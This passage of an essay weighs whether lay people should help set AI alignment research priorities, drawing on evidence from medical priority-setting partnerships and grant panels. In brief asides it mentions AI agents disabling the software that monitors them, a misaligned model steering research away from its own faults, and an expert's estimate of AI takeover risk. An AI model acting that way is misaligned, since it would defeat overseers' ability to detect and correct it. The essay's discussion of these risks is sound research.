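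Most of the interviewees already had an interest in participation, so it was probably rarer among their colleagues. The interviews also ended soon after ChatGPT's release, and several companies have since asked the public about the values their models should follow. Kallina and colleagues' newer survey still found little participation across the industry. 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Most respondents were recruited through a paid research panel, so the survey provides little evidence about the leading laboratories. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) still lists development inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a subject for future research.

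There is even less evidence that companies gain unearned approval. Sloane, Birhane and their colleagues explain how it could happen but do not measure it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines had not affected technology companies' share prices or revenue. If that is right, public approval may be worth less to these companies than critics assume, though it could still help them persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary.

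### What modest involvement might build

Supporters of modest involvement reply that it can be a first step towards greater influence. A funder is unlikely to give half the votes on a grant panel to people who have never read a proposal. Advisory work teaches lay people how funding decisions are made and shows researchers what lay people can contribute. Several of Gyopár and colleagues' interviewees said they had seen the value of involvement only after doing it. Green reports evidence that lay reviewers and panel members at the NIHR gained influence over about ten years. Birhane and colleagues add that benefits such as trust and new skills come gradually and are hard to measure, so a simple cost-benefit analysis could miss them.

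A critic could answer that appealing to benefits nobody can measure would excuse any consultation, even an empty one. Gyopár and colleagues were struck by how little researchers' complaints about time and money had changed in sixteen years. The cancer patients' experience also suggests that the training which gives lay people influence may leave them with fewer points that researchers would not have raised themselves.

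Oakland, California, partly supports both sides. The city council can approve police surveillance technology only after it has considered a recommendation from a citizens' privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit this law to years of political organising outside the city government, as the critics would expect. But the council can still overrule the commission, so Arnstein would probably have called the arrangement placation. A guaranteed place in the process seems to be worth something even without the final say, but it was not enough on its own. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

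Timing could help distinguish the two views. If modest involvement builds influence, lay members should have more effect each year even when the rules stay the same. Their effect should instead stay small until they get votes or a budget, and then jump, if influence depends on formal power. The NIHR's experience does not settle this, because the funder was also giving lay people a larger formal role. One research funder thought influence had grown possibly because a member of the public now reviewed everything.

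An alignment funder could run a better test by giving two similar lay panels the same briefing, then letting one decide and the other only advise. Its staff would write down their preferred topics and budget before either panel met. The informative cases would be those where a panel disagreed with the staff, because when they agree, the outcome is the same whether or not the panel has power. The funder would also publish its reasons whenever it overruled the advisory panel, so outsiders could judge whether it had considered the advice.

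Testing the claim about approval would need a separate experiment. Researchers could describe a company's consultation to three groups of members of the public, telling the first that it changed the company's plans, telling the second that it changed nothing, and not telling the third the outcome. If the third group trusted the company as much as the first did, companies could gain approval just by announcing a consultation.

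## The case for leaving the choice to researchers

Votes or a budget would give lay people real influence over alignment research, but the agenda improves only if they use that influence well. People who would leave the choice to researchers can accept that AI affects everyone and that chatbot users know things researchers do not. But they expect outsiders to pick worse questions, or to pick good ones too late, and they think the public could use its power better elsewhere than on a grant panel.

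### Judging what can be solved

An important question can still be a poor one to fund. Suppose a lay panel asks for a test that shows whether an AI system is lying. Almost everyone would want one, but nobody can check such a test without cases where the model's beliefs are already known. A researcher might therefore start with a smaller project, such as training a model to hide one particular fact and seeing whether a colleague can uncover it. It takes some knowledge of training to see that this is feasible and bears on the larger question.

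In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi turned this kind of judgement into a theory of how science should run itself. He compared scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because few of any one helper's pieces fit together. Putting one person in charge would limit the group to that person's abilities. The helpers do best if they work in sight of one another, so that each can spot the next step when someone else places a piece. Nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, so the group advances fastest when the person most competent to judge each step decides it. No scientist understands all of science, but each can judge neighbouring fields, and Polanyi thought that these overlapping judgements add up to a reliable scientific opinion that funders should follow.

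Polanyi's main example dates from 1945, when the committee that advised on funding for British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. One final recommendation, for a strong school of analytical chemistry, should have concerned him as a professor in Manchester, but nobody there ever mentioned it to him. However, Polanyi had opposed the exercise from the start, and universities seem to have ignored the lists, so we can't tell whether following them would have helped. The example is therefore weak support for the argument that if eminent scientists couldn't improve the agenda by listing its gaps, a lay panel would have little chance.

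His theory also fits alignment less well than it fits academic science. He left out industrial and government laboratories, where much alignment research takes place. His theory also requires researchers to see one another's work, and AI companies hide some of theirs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

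Polanyi objected to anyone steering science from the centre, including scientists. He thought a university should appoint the ablest person available, whatever their subject, and praised Manchester for filling its chair of physics in turn with specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. Alignment funders depart from this advice whenever they call for proposals on set topics. Anyone who cites Polanyi against a lay panel therefore has to explain why only a few grantmakers should steer research.

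Grantmakers presumably know the field and can tell which projects might work. That is a good reason to leave technical judgements to experts, but a lay panel can choose between problems without making those judgements. In Kitcher's procedure, experts estimate the chances of success. A funder could also have researchers remove the hopeless topics before a panel ranks the rest.

### Results that nobody asked for

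Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer science towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme to name possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, published forty years earlier. Neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later, releasing energy according to Einstein's equation relating energy to mass. Einstein couldn't have planned for this, since at least a dozen other major discoveries had to come first.

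A smaller example comes from alignment. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the system learned from their choices what to aim for. A lay panel would very likely not have funded work on a robot's backflip, but companies later used much the same approach to train chatbots.

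However, the panel might have asked for a way to teach machines things that people can recognise but not define, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues were working on. The argument from surprise is much stronger against having lay people vote on individual proposals, since they may reject anything that sounds irrelevant, than against having them set a broad aim, which leaves room for strange projects.

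The relativity story is awkward for defenders of expert choice, because Polanyi and Russell were experts of a kind and still failed to predict a use. If experts can't foresee what will be useful, that is a reason to fund many sorts of work, but not to trust their predictions more than other people's. Polanyi would have answered that scientists need only judge whether work is plausible, original and scientifically valuable, and that practical benefits follow incidentally. That may be enough for a physicist, but alignment research aims to make AI systems safer, and an elegant result that never does so fails to meet that aim.

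Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but favors a more moderate version of Polanyi's main conclusions. In alignment, this might mean reserving part of each budget for researchers' own ideas, however odd, and letting other people influence the rest.

### Public values and expert means

One argument is that the public should decide what AI systems may do and how much risk is acceptable, and experts should work out how to meet those limits, just as airline passengers can insist that flying be safe without choosing what aircraft engineers study. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The company wants informed democratic choices about whether AI systems should go on to improve themselves, but its own people set its research priorities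 and judge which ideas to pursue.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives related reasons in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), where he opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objects that broad participation uses a lot of resources and duplicates the work of existing institutions, which he would rather make more democratic. He was writing about AI governance in general, but his objection extends naturally to research. A parliament can already regulate AI companies and fund alignment research, so a citizens' panel might only repeat its work.

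Duplication is a real risk at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of government. The risk is much smaller at Coefficient Giving or Anthropic, because no parliament votes on their research budgets. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions, but acknowledges that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

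A deeper difficulty is that choosing a problem requires a value judgement. One project might have a small chance of stopping AI agents from disabling the software that monitors them, which might one day prevent a catastrophe. Another might have a good chance of making chatbots less likely to encourage users' delusions, which harm some people now. Researchers can estimate the costs and the odds, but they can't tell from their training which result is worth more. Technical details can also involve values. The designer of a monitor has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack it catches, and a hospital might want a different balance from a games studio.

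Polanyi did not think scientists could avoid value judgements. He counted the "intrinsic interest" of a subject as part of a discovery's scientific value, and wrote that scientific opinion sifts contributions through "delicate value-judgments". He was content to leave these judgements to scientists in matters of science. In alignment, leaving them to researchers would mean that their sense of what is interesting helps decide which dangers they learn to prevent.

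Defenders of researchers can reply that the value judgements are few and general. The public could decide once how to weigh rare catastrophes against everyday harms, and researchers could make the remaining decisions. Lay people would still participate, but at a level where technical ignorance matters less. How much this would change the agenda depends on why people disagree about it. Two people with identical values could disagree about Buck's complaint that mechanistic interpretability was a poor use of researchers' time. If most disputes in the field are like this, knowing the public's values will resolve few of them.

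A funder could find out whether researchers and lay people value topics differently by asking both groups to score each topic twice, for the chance of success and for how much success would matter. If the importance scores were similar, the funder would lose little by leaving the choice to researchers. Large differences would show that researchers had been making a value judgement on other people's behalf.

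### Whether there is time

Some people who would welcome public involvement in principle think AI is advancing too fast for it. One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate, which is that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, largely software work. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyses METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

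Christiano, who led the backflip research, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). This is only one expert's judgement, but a funder who shares it will resist anything that delays research.

Medicine's best-known method, the James Lind Alliance's priority setting partnership, is slow by this standard, usually taking 12 to 18 months. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. A partnership that began in December 2026 would publish its list of priorities between December 2027 and June 2028, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Christiano is right about the next three years, the partnership would take a third to half of that time before anyone started a project.

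But a funder could keep paying for current projects while a panel meets and use the panel's advice in its next call for proposals, or choose a faster method of consultation. Some questions also stay relevant longer than others. A request to study how one model behaves in one test may be obsolete within months, but when the next generation of models arrives, people will probably still want to know why an AI agent ignored an instruction.

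A short deadline also makes mistakes harder to correct. If there is time for only one or two rounds of research, a funder that backs the wrong problem may not be able to try another, so a few weeks spent checking the choice with lay people could be worthwhile. They would have to be able to spot the mistake, and they are more likely to notice a neglected harm than an unworkable method.

Urgency also fits badly with Polanyi's defence of scientific freedom, because he allowed that scientists might willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Someone who thinks alignment is an emergency can still want researchers to set the agenda, but can't easily argue that they should pursue whatever questions their science raises.

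### When AI systems do more of the research

Once a researcher has chosen a question, AI agents now do much of the work that follows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed what they delegated over the same period (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). OpenAI expects an automated researcher to work on alignment too.

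If agents do more of the coding and testing, choosing research questions makes up more of what people contribute. The choice still matters when labour is plentiful, because experiments use scarce computing power. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

However, models are improving at some of the choices inside a project. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models the same eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments so that the models' programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt set the standard.

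The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

Choosing which problem deserves an experiment is a separate task from choosing an efficient experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems themselves and deliberately made the results quick and easy to check. A model might find the cheapest way to make a chatbot resist malicious prompts without assessing whether that problem deserves the money.

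Models have done worse when they had more freedom. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one.

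In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. On average, the models' ideas matched those in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The models matched people much more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the approach. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI also marked the AI ones down most heavily on their chance of success.

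Some of the models were small or old, and none of the four areas was alignment. The comparison also favors models that share researchers' habits, so a model that noticed a neglected problem would score badly. Zhong and colleagues checked for this and found that experts rated AI proposals lowest when the ideas appeared in no human paper, though these experts may have had the same blind spots as the field. If the pattern holds for alignment, finding a problem worth studying is easier than finding a way to solve it. Lay people could then help find problems while researchers kept control of the methods.

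Further progress in AI would weaken researchers' claim to decide. OpenAI's staff still complained about their agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If researchers should set the agenda because they are the best judges of what will work, a model that judged better should replace them. Many would reject this in alignment, since a misaligned model could favour research that leaves its own faults undiscovered. They might add that people rather than models should decide because they will live with the results, but that reason applies to lay people as much as to researchers.

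## Do patients ask for different research, and do their votes count?

Critics of lay participation expect lay people to choose worse questions than researchers would, or to have no effect on the choice. Medicine offers a partial check on both predictions. Researchers have compared the questions patients want answered with the studies under way, and recalculated grant panels' scores without the lay members' votes.

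### From an open survey to a Top 10

Much of the evidence on patients' questions comes from the James Lind Alliance's priority setting partnerships. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, describe the method that 14 partnerships used between April 2007 and March 2013, on subjects that included asthma, schizophrenia and pressure ulcers:

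1. The partnership surveys patients, carers and clinicians online and by post. It asks an open question, such as what they would like research to find out about treating eczema. It also looks for unanswered questions in the research literature.
2. An information specialist tidies the answers and combines similar ones, with advice from the partnership's steering group.
3. The partnership removes questions that research has already answered. A question stays if no reliable systematic review (a study that gathers and assesses all the research on a question) has dealt with it in the past three years, or if a recent review left the answer uncertain.
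4. Patients, carers and clinicians vote on the remaining questions, usually online over one or two months. The vote produces a shortlist of up to 30.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet for a workshop and agree on the ten most important questions, known as the Top 10.

The check for existing answers is partly statistical. A treatment's effect counts as uncertain if its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, includes the possibility of no effect. Someone with clinical knowledge also has to confirm that a statistically significant effect is large enough to matter to patients.

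The workshop uses the nominal group technique. People in small groups take turns arguing for moving a question up or down, then rank the list. The organisers combine the groups' rankings into a starting list for the next round, and they change the groups' membership at least once. After up to three rounds, everyone meets to settle the Top 10. Neutral facilitators try to give patients and professionals equal time to speak, which matters because the discussions are often emotional. Clinicians vote at every stage, so the Top 10 doesn't show what patients would have chosen on their own.

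### Patients' questions and researchers' trials

The Alliance was founded partly because of a study of osteoarthritis of the knee by Tallon and colleagues (2000). As Crowe and colleagues summarise it, patients had little interest in drug trials, which made up the vast majority of published studies of treatments. They wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of teaching people to cope with the condition. The rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners in the study largely agreed with them. The disagreement was therefore between researchers and the people who use research, and a funder might have discovered much of it by asking clinicians alone.

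Crowe and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across many conditions. The 14 partnerships' 149 priorities mentioned 126 treatments. Crowe and colleagues compared these with the treatments in a random sample of 1,682 studies, mostly clinical trials, that recruited patients in the UK and appeared in an international registry between 2003 and 2012.

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
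|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostic tests | 23% | about 30% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as exercise, psychological therapy, education and the organisation of care | 59% | about 30% | 3% |

Even in non-commercial trials, drugs were twice as common as in the partnerships' priorities. This comparison is more informative than the one with drug companies' trials, because charities and public funders have no product to sell.

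Some of this gap may come from how Crowe and colleagues made the comparison. They sampled trials from the whole of medicine, whereas the priorities covered 14 subjects, including cleft lip, for which few drug trials would be expected. A registry of clinical trials may also miss non-drug research that uses other methods. And priorities that named no treatment went into the bottom row of the table, even if the answer might be a drug. One such question was which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia. But the partnerships' drug share would match that of non-commercial trials only if about a third of the 74 entries in that row were really drug questions.

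Crowe and colleagues also had a stake in the result. Chalmers helped found the Alliance, Crowe ran at least one of its partnerships, and Fenton worked on the database of unanswered questions whose standards the partnerships applied. Crowe and Fenton classified the treatments themselves and consulted Chalmers when they were unsure. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Tallon and colleagues had found the same pattern before the Alliance existed. However, the classification would have been more convincing if independent researchers had done it without knowing which list each treatment came from.

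Crowe and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap apart from commercial influence. The first is that some questions may never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much enthusiastic support. The second is that drugs are easier to test. A trial can compare a pill with an identical dummy pill, but a dummy version of physiotherapy is much harder to devise. The second reason supports leaving the choice to researchers, since it suggests that they had noticed the other treatments and judged them harder to study. Even if they did, they may not have chosen well, because a trial can be easy to run and still be a waste.

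Funders can also widen an agenda by choosing topics themselves. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chalmers and colleagues of British trials that non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly waited for researchers to propose trials, and the trials they funded were mainly of drugs and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Government health programmes mostly set priorities before inviting proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and a much wider range of health problems. The government programmes had a different job from the research council, so the method of funding may not explain the whole difference. Still, a study of a lay panel's effect should compare the panel with a funder that sets its own topics, as well as with one that waits for researchers' proposals.

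### The questions that never reached a vote

A partnership can rank only the questions that its rules allow. Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015), in *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, examined the suggestions that the type 1 diabetes partnership rejected. The partnership received 1,143 suggestions from 583 people in 2010. An information specialist rejected 249 of them, or 22%, because they did not concern uncertainty about a treatment.

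The rule affected some groups much more than others. Among patients and carers, 36% had at least one suggestion rejected, compared with 17% of people with no personal experience of the disease. Carers who were not patients themselves had the highest rate, at 54%. These figures count people rather than suggestions, so sending in more ideas raised a person's chance of being counted. But most respondents sent only one or two, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

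Many of the rejected suggestions were about curing diabetes, preventing it or finding its cause. Others were about the disease's day-to-day behaviour, such as unexplained swings in blood glucose, or about health policy and costs. Some would have given a researcher little to work with, such as a request for a cure with no further detail, but others were quite specific. One person asked whether inhaled steroids for asthma might cause type 1 diabetes, which a researcher could investigate by comparing people who had used them with people who hadn't.

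The partnership made this rule because its funding was partly tied to research on treatments, and because the survey had asked about treatments and many respondents had not answered the question it asked. But when the partnership decided what counted as a valid question, its steering group included no patient representatives. The group could consult a panel of people with diabetes, and it acknowledged that this arrangement was less than ideal.

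At the final workshop, patients and clinicians noticed that questions about a cure were missing and asked for them to be included. The partnership added one as an overarching priority, but narrowed it to whether stem cell therapy is an effective treatment or cure. It restored no other type of question.

Snow and colleagues argue that a study of patients' influence may only measure how much influence the organisers allowed. This applies to Crowe and colleagues' comparison, because the type 1 diabetes partnership was one of the 14 it covered. The comparison shows that patients and clinicians wanted different treatments tested, but not how many patients would have preferred research on causes or prevention to research on any treatment. Snow had type 1 diabetes and joined that partnership as a patient representative in its later stages, and Crowe facilitated it. They were not neutral, but they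 had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a process they had worked on.

### Two votes on a panel of seventeen

Lay people can also take part later, on grant panels. The US Department of Defense gave breast cancer survivors with experience of advocacy a full vote on the panels for its breast cancer research programme. *Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review* (Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues, 2002) analysed 42 panels from the programme's 1995 round, on which 85 lay reviewers and 638 scientists scored 2,190 proposals from 1.0 (outstanding) to 5.0 (acceptable).

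Andejeski and colleagues recalculated each proposal's final score without the lay votes. The score stayed the same for 76.2% of proposals. The lay votes had improved the scores of 15.2% and worsened those of 8.6%. The difference exceeded 0.1 in 13 cases.

Lay reviewers and scientists generally voted alike, but the size of the panels would have hidden many disagreements. An average panel had about 17 members, two of them lay. If the 15 scientists gave a proposal a mean score of S and the two lay members gave it a mean of L, the panel's score was

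(15S + 2L) / 17 = S + (2/17)(L − S).

If the lay members scored a proposal half a point worse than the scientists did, the panel's score would move by 2/17 × 0.5, or about 0.06. If the programme rounded scores to one decimal place, as the reported differences suggest, rounding would often remove a change that small. The lay members would have to differ from the scientists by 0.85 points to move the score by 0.1. Even then, the change would affect funding only if the proposal was very close to the cut-off.

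The recalculation also removes only the lay members' votes, not the effect of what they said in the meeting. A survivor might persuade 15 scientists to mark down a trial by pointing out that few women would agree to join it. Removing the survivor's own vote would then barely change the result, even though the survivor had decided it. Scientists could also talk lay members out of an objection. The similarity in voting could therefore reflect a lot of lay influence or very little.

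Afterwards, 84% of the scientists said the lay members' presence had been beneficial, and 75% saw no drawbacks. The lay members' votes helped a proposal almost twice as often as they harmed one, which gives little support to the fear that lay reviewers reject research that sounds irrelevant to them. They may still have penalised unusual ideas and favoured familiar ones, which overall percentages would not show.

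### When lay reviewers have a larger share

A very different result came from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which the US Congress created in 2010 to fund comparisons of treatments that matter to patients. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues, 2018) summarises a study by Fleurence and colleagues of PCORI's first funding round. Three scientists scored each of 480 proposals online, without discussing them, and the top 152 went through to a second phase. There, four new reviewers scored each proposal again: two scientists, one patient and one other "stakeholder", such as a nurse or a patient advocate. The best 98 went to a meeting of 21 reviewers, who discussed and scored them again. PCORI funded the top 25.

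Only 13 of those 25 had been in the scientists' top 25 after the first phase. Fleurence and colleagues took this as a sign that patients and stakeholders had influenced the decisions. They certainly had more opportunity than in the breast cancer programme, because they made up 52 of the 111 reviewers in the second phase. But several other things changed between the two rankings:

- The scientists in the second phase had not taken part in the first, and might have disagreed with their predecessors even without patients present.
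- Reviewers now discussed the proposals, and could read the first group's criticisms.
- The first ranking rested on three people's scores for each proposal, so luck in who reviewed it could easily move a proposal in or out of the top 25.

Luck can have a large effect on grant decisions. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* analysed the scores that Australian panel members gave to about 2,700 proposals. It found that, allowing for random variation in the scores, 59% of the 620 funded proposals would sometimes have missed out, and only 9% of all proposals would always have been funded.

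PCORI's study followed one group of proposals through one process, without a comparison. To isolate the effect of lay reviewers, PCORI would have needed a second, all-scientist panel to discuss and score the same 98 proposals. If the two panels' choices differed more than those of two all-scientist panels would by chance, the excess would be a fair estimate of lay influence. Without that second panel, the study can't separate the lay reviewers' effect on the 12 newcomers in the final 25 from the effects of new scientists, discussion and chance.

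Scientists also seem to have influenced lay reviewers more than the reverse. The two groups' scores moved closer together after discussion, and *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* (Frank, Forsythe and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients and stakeholders changed theirs more than scientists did. The lay reviewers may have learned something about the proposals, or deferred to people with more authority. Some reviewers told Fleurence and colleagues that they sensed a hierarchy in the room, and scientists worried about some lay reviewers' technical knowledge.

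PCORI dealt with the difference in expertise by limiting which criteria patients score. *How and why funders support engaged research* describes its later system, in which scientists score five criteria and patients and other stakeholders score three of them: the potential to improve care, whether the research centres on patients, and how well it involves them. Only scientists score technical merit, which makes sense, but it is odd that only they score the impact of the condition under study, because patients have at least as good a claim to judge how much a disease matters. PCORI's staff and board then make the final decision. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, say PCORI's revised process gave all stakeholders equal authority over the criteria, which is hard to reconcile with this system.

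The University of California, Irvine came closer to a proper comparison in 2016, when it awarded small grants for early medical research. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* (Treem, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) reports that local community reviewers scored 42 of the 53 proposals. The university used only the scientists' scores to choose 19 proposals for the next stage. If it had also counted the community scores, four of the 19 would have been different, but the scientists' top 14 would all still have gone through. The two groups' scores for overall impact differed by only 0.07 on average.

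A panel of scientists and a mixed panel of scientists and community reviewers then discussed four of the same proposals. They sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. The scientists-only panel thought one applicant's extensive early data would help attract more money later. Members of the mixed panel thought it might mean the project was too advanced for this kind of grant. The mixed panel lowered the scores of three of the four proposals, but only scientists had spoken in favour of changing them, so it would be wrong to attribute the difference to the community reviewers.

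These reviewers made little attempt to use their influence. They rarely commented on scientific methods, and in a survey they said that influencing which topics were funded was one of their weakest reasons for taking part. They were also unusual lay people, since most had advanced degrees, some were doctors, and all had some connection with the university's institute. Most proposals concerned laboratory work or first tests in people, where patients' experience is probably less useful than in research on everyday care.

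### A separate stage for the community

Recio-Saucedo and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that gave a committee of community representatives its own stage of review instead of a few votes among scientists. After scientists had reviewed the proposals in the usual way, the committee, whose members had taken an intensive course on peer review and the programme's aims, reviewed them again for relevance to the community. As a result, the university funded nine projects that it would not otherwise have chosen.

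This is clearer evidence of an effect on funding than PCORI's, because the university could compare the final selection with the one its usual method would have produced. Members of a separate committee can choose a relevant project over one with a slightly better scientific score without having to outvote 15 scientists, as two members of a large panel would. Scientists still protect technical quality by reviewing proposals first. In another funding round, the university's research institute, ICTR, sent only highly scored proposals to a scientific committee and a community committee before choosing 14 projects.

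The programme led to six grants from outside funders and seven peer-reviewed papers. Community involvement therefore didn't prevent respectable research, but these results don't show that the nine projects were better than the ones they replaced. To judge that, someone would have to follow the projects that lost their places, which may have found funding elsewhere.

A separate stage does not guarantee community members a say in the final decision. *The Forge AHEAD Center Pilot Plus program* describes another American scheme, in which two members of a community board write comments on each proposal. The board's chair then joins the scientific committee in reviewing the applications, and an executive committee decides. Again, one person represents the community among many scientists, although the written comments may carry some weight.

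### A randomised test

*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups to different conditions at random, in six communities in north-western Quebec. The trial was a stronger test of what patients change, although the communities were choosing ways to improve healthcare rather than topics for research. It made use of the regional health authority's requirement in 2010–2011 that each community's health centre set priorities for treating and preventing chronic disease. The centres had to choose from 37 measures of quality, and their choices went into their financial contracts with the authority.

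First, 83 patients across the six communities attended one-day meetings, where they described their experiences of care, learned about local services and each voted for five measures. Three health centres were then chosen at random to involve patients in the decision. At those centres, professionals saw the results of the patients' vote and deliberated for two days with five or six of the patients. At the other three, professionals deliberated for two days without patients and without seeing the vote. All the centres used similar moderators and a version of the nominal group technique.

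Involving patients changed the priorities. Centres that involved them gave more weight to access to primary care, support for people managing their own illness, patients' part in treatment decisions, and partnerships with community organisations. Professionals deciding without patients gave more weight to reducing emergency visits, cooperation between healthcare organisations, and the technical quality of care for single diseases. None of them chose timely appointments with a primary care provider, which had come second in the patients' vote.

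Boivin and colleagues measured agreement between patients and professionals with a correlation coefficient, where 0 means no agreement between their rankings and 1 means identical rankings. The coefficient rose from 0.27 to 0.69 at the centres that involved patients, and from 0.18 to 0.19 at the others. The rise was 0.41 greater with patients (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). The "41% increase" in agreement that Boivin and colleagues report is this difference of 0.41, not a 41% rise from the starting level.

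Professionals came to favour timely appointments, while patients became keener on support for self-care and put less emphasis on respect and empathy. Critics could reasonably see this last change as professionals persuading patients to adopt their views. But professionals who worked with patients ended up with different priorities from those who didn't, so patients must have influenced them too.

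Involving patients cost an average of $9,427 per community and made setting priorities 17% more expensive. Most of the money paid for participants' time and expenses, recruitment and a professional facilitator. Reaching agreement took 10% longer. Professionals were as willing to use the chosen measures as their colleagues at the other centres, though with only six communities the trial could easily have missed a small difference.

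Patients had more weight in this trial than in the breast cancer programme. They made up 17 of the 61 people in the deliberations (28%), compared with about 12% on the cancer panels, and all of them had spent a day preparing. Boivin and colleagues think this preparation, together with the earlier vote and skilled moderation, may explain why their patients had more effect than the one or two representatives who commonly sit on a committee. The trial tested all of these together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

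The communities were small, and the regional authority supported the project, which may have made professionals more willing to listen. Experts had drawn up most of the list of 37 measures before the trial began, and patients and professionals who tested a draft had two added. Choosing from such a list was easier than choosing research, because patients already knew whether they could get an appointment when they needed one, and nobody had to predict whether an experiment would work. Boivin and colleagues did not test whether the new priorities changed the care people received.

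## Do the priorities patients choose get funded?

The health centres in the Quebec trial had to write their priorities into contracts with the regional authority, but nobody has to act on a Top 10. The partnership publishes it and tries to persuade funders and researchers to take it up, often after its own money has run out. More than 150 partnerships had published lists by 2024 (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, 2024). Some researchers have looked for studies that followed these lists, while others have checked which priorities a field's grants match.

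### How many priorities lead to research

The widest count comes from Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, which examined 525 Top 10 priorities and found that 17% had led to funded research, either under way or complete. In total, 45% had led to "translational work", which includes funded research and earlier steps, such as a brief in which a funder describes a study it wants to commission. On average, 1.67 priorities in each Top 10 led to funded research.

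Tatum's summary is undated, but the dissertation was probably written between 2021 and 2024. The summary uses classifications from a project by Crocker, Ogden and Moore, who coded lists published between 2016 and 2020. In *Priorities for Health and Care Research* (2023), they thanked Tatum, then a master's student at Oxford. Tatum had left the university by June 2024. The newest lists may therefore have had only a year or two to attract funding.

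The summary doesn't identify the source of its data on outcomes either. If Tatum relied on the Alliance's website, 17% is probably too low. Crocker and colleagues also checked what 101 partnerships had published on the site or through links from it, and evidence of funded research was among the items most often missing.

Even an exact figure would not measure the lists' influence, because researchers might have found money for many of the roughly 89 priorities it represents without a partnership. To estimate the effect of a Top 10, someone would need to compare its questions with similar ones that missed the list. Most partnerships already publish the data for this, a full ranking of the 20 to 30 questions discussed at the final workshop. If question 10 attracts funding no more often than question 11, a place in the Top 10 probably has little effect on funding.

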